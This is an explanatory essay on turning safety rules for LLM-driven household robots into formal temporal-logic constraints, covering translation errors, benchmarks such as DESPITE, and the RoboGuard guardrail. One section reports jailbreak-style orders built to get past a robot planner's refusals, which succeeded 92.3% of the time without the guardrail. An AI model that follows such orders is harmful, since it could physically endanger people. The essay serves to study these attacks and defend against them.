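A model has to interpret a constitution again for every instruction. If the rules are instead translated once into formal constraints, an ordinary program can check every plan against them, but it will also enforce any mistake in the translation every time.

The correct formula for the kitchen rule is "always (NOT plastic-near-heat)", where "near" means closer than 15 cm. Suppose a model writes this instead:

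always (NOT on(bowl, hob))

This forbids too little. A planner looking for the shortest plan will choose the nearest surface that is not the hob, the worktop right beside it. The bowl may end up 2.5 cm from the hot plate, where Ertle's illustrative table gives 0.073 as the upper limit for the likelihood of fire.

Now suppose the model interprets "away from heat sources" as "not in the same room":

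always (NOT in-kitchen(bowl))

The user wants the bowl beside the kitchen sink, so every plan that reaches the goal breaks this rule, and the planner finds none.

The planner satisfies the first formula because it checks the plan only against the formula, without access to what the engineer meant. A mathematical proof that the plan obeys the formula would be correct but would not reveal the mistake. That mistake may stay hidden until a bowl melts, while the second becomes obvious as soon as the robot refuses the order.

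A planner's ability to solve a translated problem is therefore weak evidence that the translation is correct. Zhang and colleagues cite the Planetarium test, in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A planner could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, so about 70% were solvable but described the wrong problem. Newer models may translate better, but solvability would still be a poor test of meaning.

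Sometimes the English sentence is ambiguous. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives credit for any formula that is logically equivalent to the expected one, but acknowledges that a single requirement can have several plausible translations that are not equivalent. One example is "keep the bowl off the hob until the plate is cool". In linear temporal logic, the usual "until" also requires the plate to become cool at some point. If the plate never cools, the robot breaks the rule even if it never brings the bowl near the hob. A weaker version of "until" avoids this and is probably what the engineer wants.

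### Catching a wrong translation

*Back-translation* turns the formula back into English without using the original sentence. The first faulty formula becomes "the bowl is never on the hob", and an engineer can see that the area beside the hob is missing. A simple program with one fixed phrase for each symbol is safer than a language model, which might produce "keep the bowl away from the hob" and hide the mistake.

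*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines back-translation with a measure of how well repeated translations of the same sentence agree. The combined score helps separate correct formulas from incorrect ones, and the system can withhold doubtful ones. If one translation in five leaves out the area beside the hob, the engineer can see from the disagreement that something may be wrong. But if the model misreads "away from" the same way every time, all five translations will agree on the wrong formula.

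An engineer can also write down some situations, decide what the rule should do in each, and compare the formula's results:

| Situation | Intended result | "Never on the hob" | "Never in the kitchen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl on the hob | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Plastic bowl 2.5 cm from the plate | Forbid | Allow | Forbid |
| Robot carries the bowl 5 cm above the hob | Forbid | Allow | Forbid |
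| Plastic bowl by the sink, 1 m from the hob | Allow | Allow | Forbid |

The first situation alone would reveal neither mistake. The most useful tests are close to the rule's limit, such as the same bowl at 14 cm and at 16 cm. Sermanet and colleagues used a model to make their questions harder by adding a detail that should reverse the answer, and an engineer could generate test situations in the same way. A person should still decide the intended results, because a model that misread the rule might repeat its mistake in the tests.

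Human reviewers found many problems that automatic checks had missed in DESPITE, a planning benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 33,728 planning tasks, each with formal conditions for when an action is dangerous. Automatic checks eliminated 46% of them, although the model had up to five attempts at each. People then rejected 32.6% of the remaining 18,219 tasks because the danger logic was questionable or incomplete, or because the setting was unrealistic for a robot. Reviewing thousands of tasks is a lot of work, but a manufacturer with a few dozen general safety principles would have far fewer formulas to read.

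### RoboGuard

General rules need translating again whenever a robot enters a new place. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to do this while the robot is working. They gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

The robot keeps a map of the places and objects around it, showing where it can travel and where it can reach each object from. A language model takes one rule at a time, reasons step by step about what the rule means for the things on the map, and then writes constraints on the robot's actions in temporal logic. For the salad bowl, a constraint might be "always (NOT place(bowl, hob))".

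This model never receives the user's order, so a user can't use the order to make it drop a rule. A separate language model plans how to carry out the order. An ordinary program then converts the constraints into a state machine and checks the plan against it one action at a time. The robot carries out the plan if it passes; otherwise, the program replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

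RoboGuard updates its constraints as the robot's map changes. In one trial, the robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped the robot from driving into them.

Most of the tests used deliberately harmful orders like this one, in simulated offices and outdoor areas:

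| Type of order | Harmful orders that succeeded without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful order | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Order designed to get around the planner's refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, by someone with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. Removing its step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of harmful orders in the office building from 4.3% to 12.8%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful orders designed to get past the planner. Even if those trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%.

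Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the checking program always produces a plan that is safe according to the constraints it receives. The failures occurred when the language model did not write the right constraint, for example when this required recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend separating formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. By that standard, RoboGuard's check has a formal guarantee, but only test results support its translation of the rules.

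RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and the language model has more to reason about as the map and the list of rules grow. Temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on how the robot moves, as with an arm that needs 12.5 cm to stop.

### Planning around dangers that nobody mentions

The user who sends the robot to the sink with a salad bowl means no harm but has forgotten about the hob. DESPITE tests this kind of case. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can leave the knife on the table, or put it in a drawer and close the drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, but only the second keeps the knife away from the child.

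The benchmark contains 12,279 tasks based on household planning problems, hospital injury records and a database of social norms. The model receives a written list of the objects, the possible actions, the goal and relevant facts such as "child near table", but not the conditions that make an action dangerous. A program then runs the plan and checks its safety with the danger counter described earlier. Because this check doesn't use a language model, the same plan always gets the same result.

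Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. A plan was valid if it could be carried out and reached the goal. They also measured how often a model avoided danger even when its plan was invalid, by treating each action's requirements as met and checking whether the plan triggered a danger. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Valid plans | Valid and safe plans | Danger avoided, valid or not |
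|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0% | 41.4% |

The top three models almost always found a valid plan, but their rates of safe plans differed by about 25 percentage points. Of GPT-5's plans, 86.9% were valid and safe when the dangers were physical, compared with 63.5% when they were social, such as invading someone's privacy.

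Larger models improved much more at planning than at avoiding danger. Across 18 open-source models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to the rate of valid plans but only 4.5 points to the rate of avoiding danger. The rate of safe plans rose by 12 points, mainly because more of the plans were valid.

The small models' scores may overstate how well they avoid danger. A plan that does nothing useful can avoid danger by accident, because the program skips any action that doesn't exist in the task. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the measure every time, but that sample is too small to rule out occasional errors.

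A real kitchen offers many more irrelevant actions than a simple test problem. Adding 2 to 64 such actions to each of 50 test tasks lowered the rate of safe plans by an average of 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still found a valid plan almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 points.

These percentages don't predict how often a household robot would cause harm. The researchers chose the 1,044 tasks because they were difficult for a group of seven models, and ran the tests in November 2025, so newer models may do better. A robot would also have to perceive the kitchen for itself instead of receiving a complete description.

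Jindal and colleagues tested whether models follow a safety rule they are given, which DESPITE doesn't test. They gave models constraints such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and pictures in which the model had to point to objects it could safely handle. Models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases, though some of these errors may come from misreading the picture. After extra training on 200 examples, a Google DeepMind robotics model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models tested. A manufacturer would still be wise to check the model's plans with a separate program.

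A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model supervising a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in July without giving any scores. A related announcement, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), reports that the new model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear.

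### Can a model supply the risk value?

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the probabilities language models assign to household accidents with how often those accidents happen. Researchers have tested easier things, such as whether a model can rank hazards sensibly.

In *CAPSafe* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated the severity of hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. People agreed with the resulting order for 28 of 30 pairs of hazards, but each pair came from two different severity levels, which left out the closest comparisons. The models may also agree because they learned from similar texts.

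Such an order, like Ertle's worksheet points, can rank hazards for study, but a planner also needs the size of each risk value. Suppose two models both rate the hob as riskier than the worktop, but one gives the hob a risk value of 0.02 and the other 0.2. If the hob is three steps away and a risk-free worktop is nine steps away, the 2010 cost formula gives the worktop a cost of 9 and the hob a cost of 5 with the first model or 23 with the second. The robot therefore puts the bowl on the hob with the first model and on the worktop with the second.

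Other scales have the same problem. *GuardianBench* (2026) rates the likelihood of an accident from 1 to 5, where 3 means that an accident is "possible". That could describe a chance of one in ten or one in 100,000.

The probability a model gives that an instruction is unsafe may differ from the probability that following it would cause harm. *CATWAY* (2026) has a model assign probabilities to an instruction being clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, which add up to 1. A model might assign 0.95 to "unsafe" for "leave the bowl beside the hob", although only one such placement in 1,000 would start a fire. A planner that used 0.95 as the probability of fire would overestimate it by a factor of 950.

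Video-generation models could in principle show what happens to the bowl, but they do not yet predict accidents well. *ICAT* (2026) tested them on 909 cases based on real incidents. On the 291 cases involving heat or fire, Wan2.5, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 had average scores of 0.010, 0.112 and 0.215, even when counting the best of eight attempts. These scores measure how well the videos showed the outcome, not the probability of an accident.

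A researcher can test calibration by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average with the share of its cases in which the accident happened. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses this method and the *Brier score* to test predictors trained on robot data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an accident, 0 for none).

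Rare accidents make such tests difficult. If one fire occurs in every 10,000 placements, a model that always predicts the correct probability of 0.0001 has a Brier score of 0.00009999. A model that always predicts zero scores 0.0001, which is almost identical, even though a planner relying on it would have no protection against fires.

Researchers could start with more common events, such as a plastic bowl softening when left 5 cm from a hot plate for ten minutes. A laboratory could run hundreds of trials and compare how often the bowl softens with the model's predictions. The laboratory should not publish the results until it has tested the model, because the model might otherwise have learned the answers from its training data.
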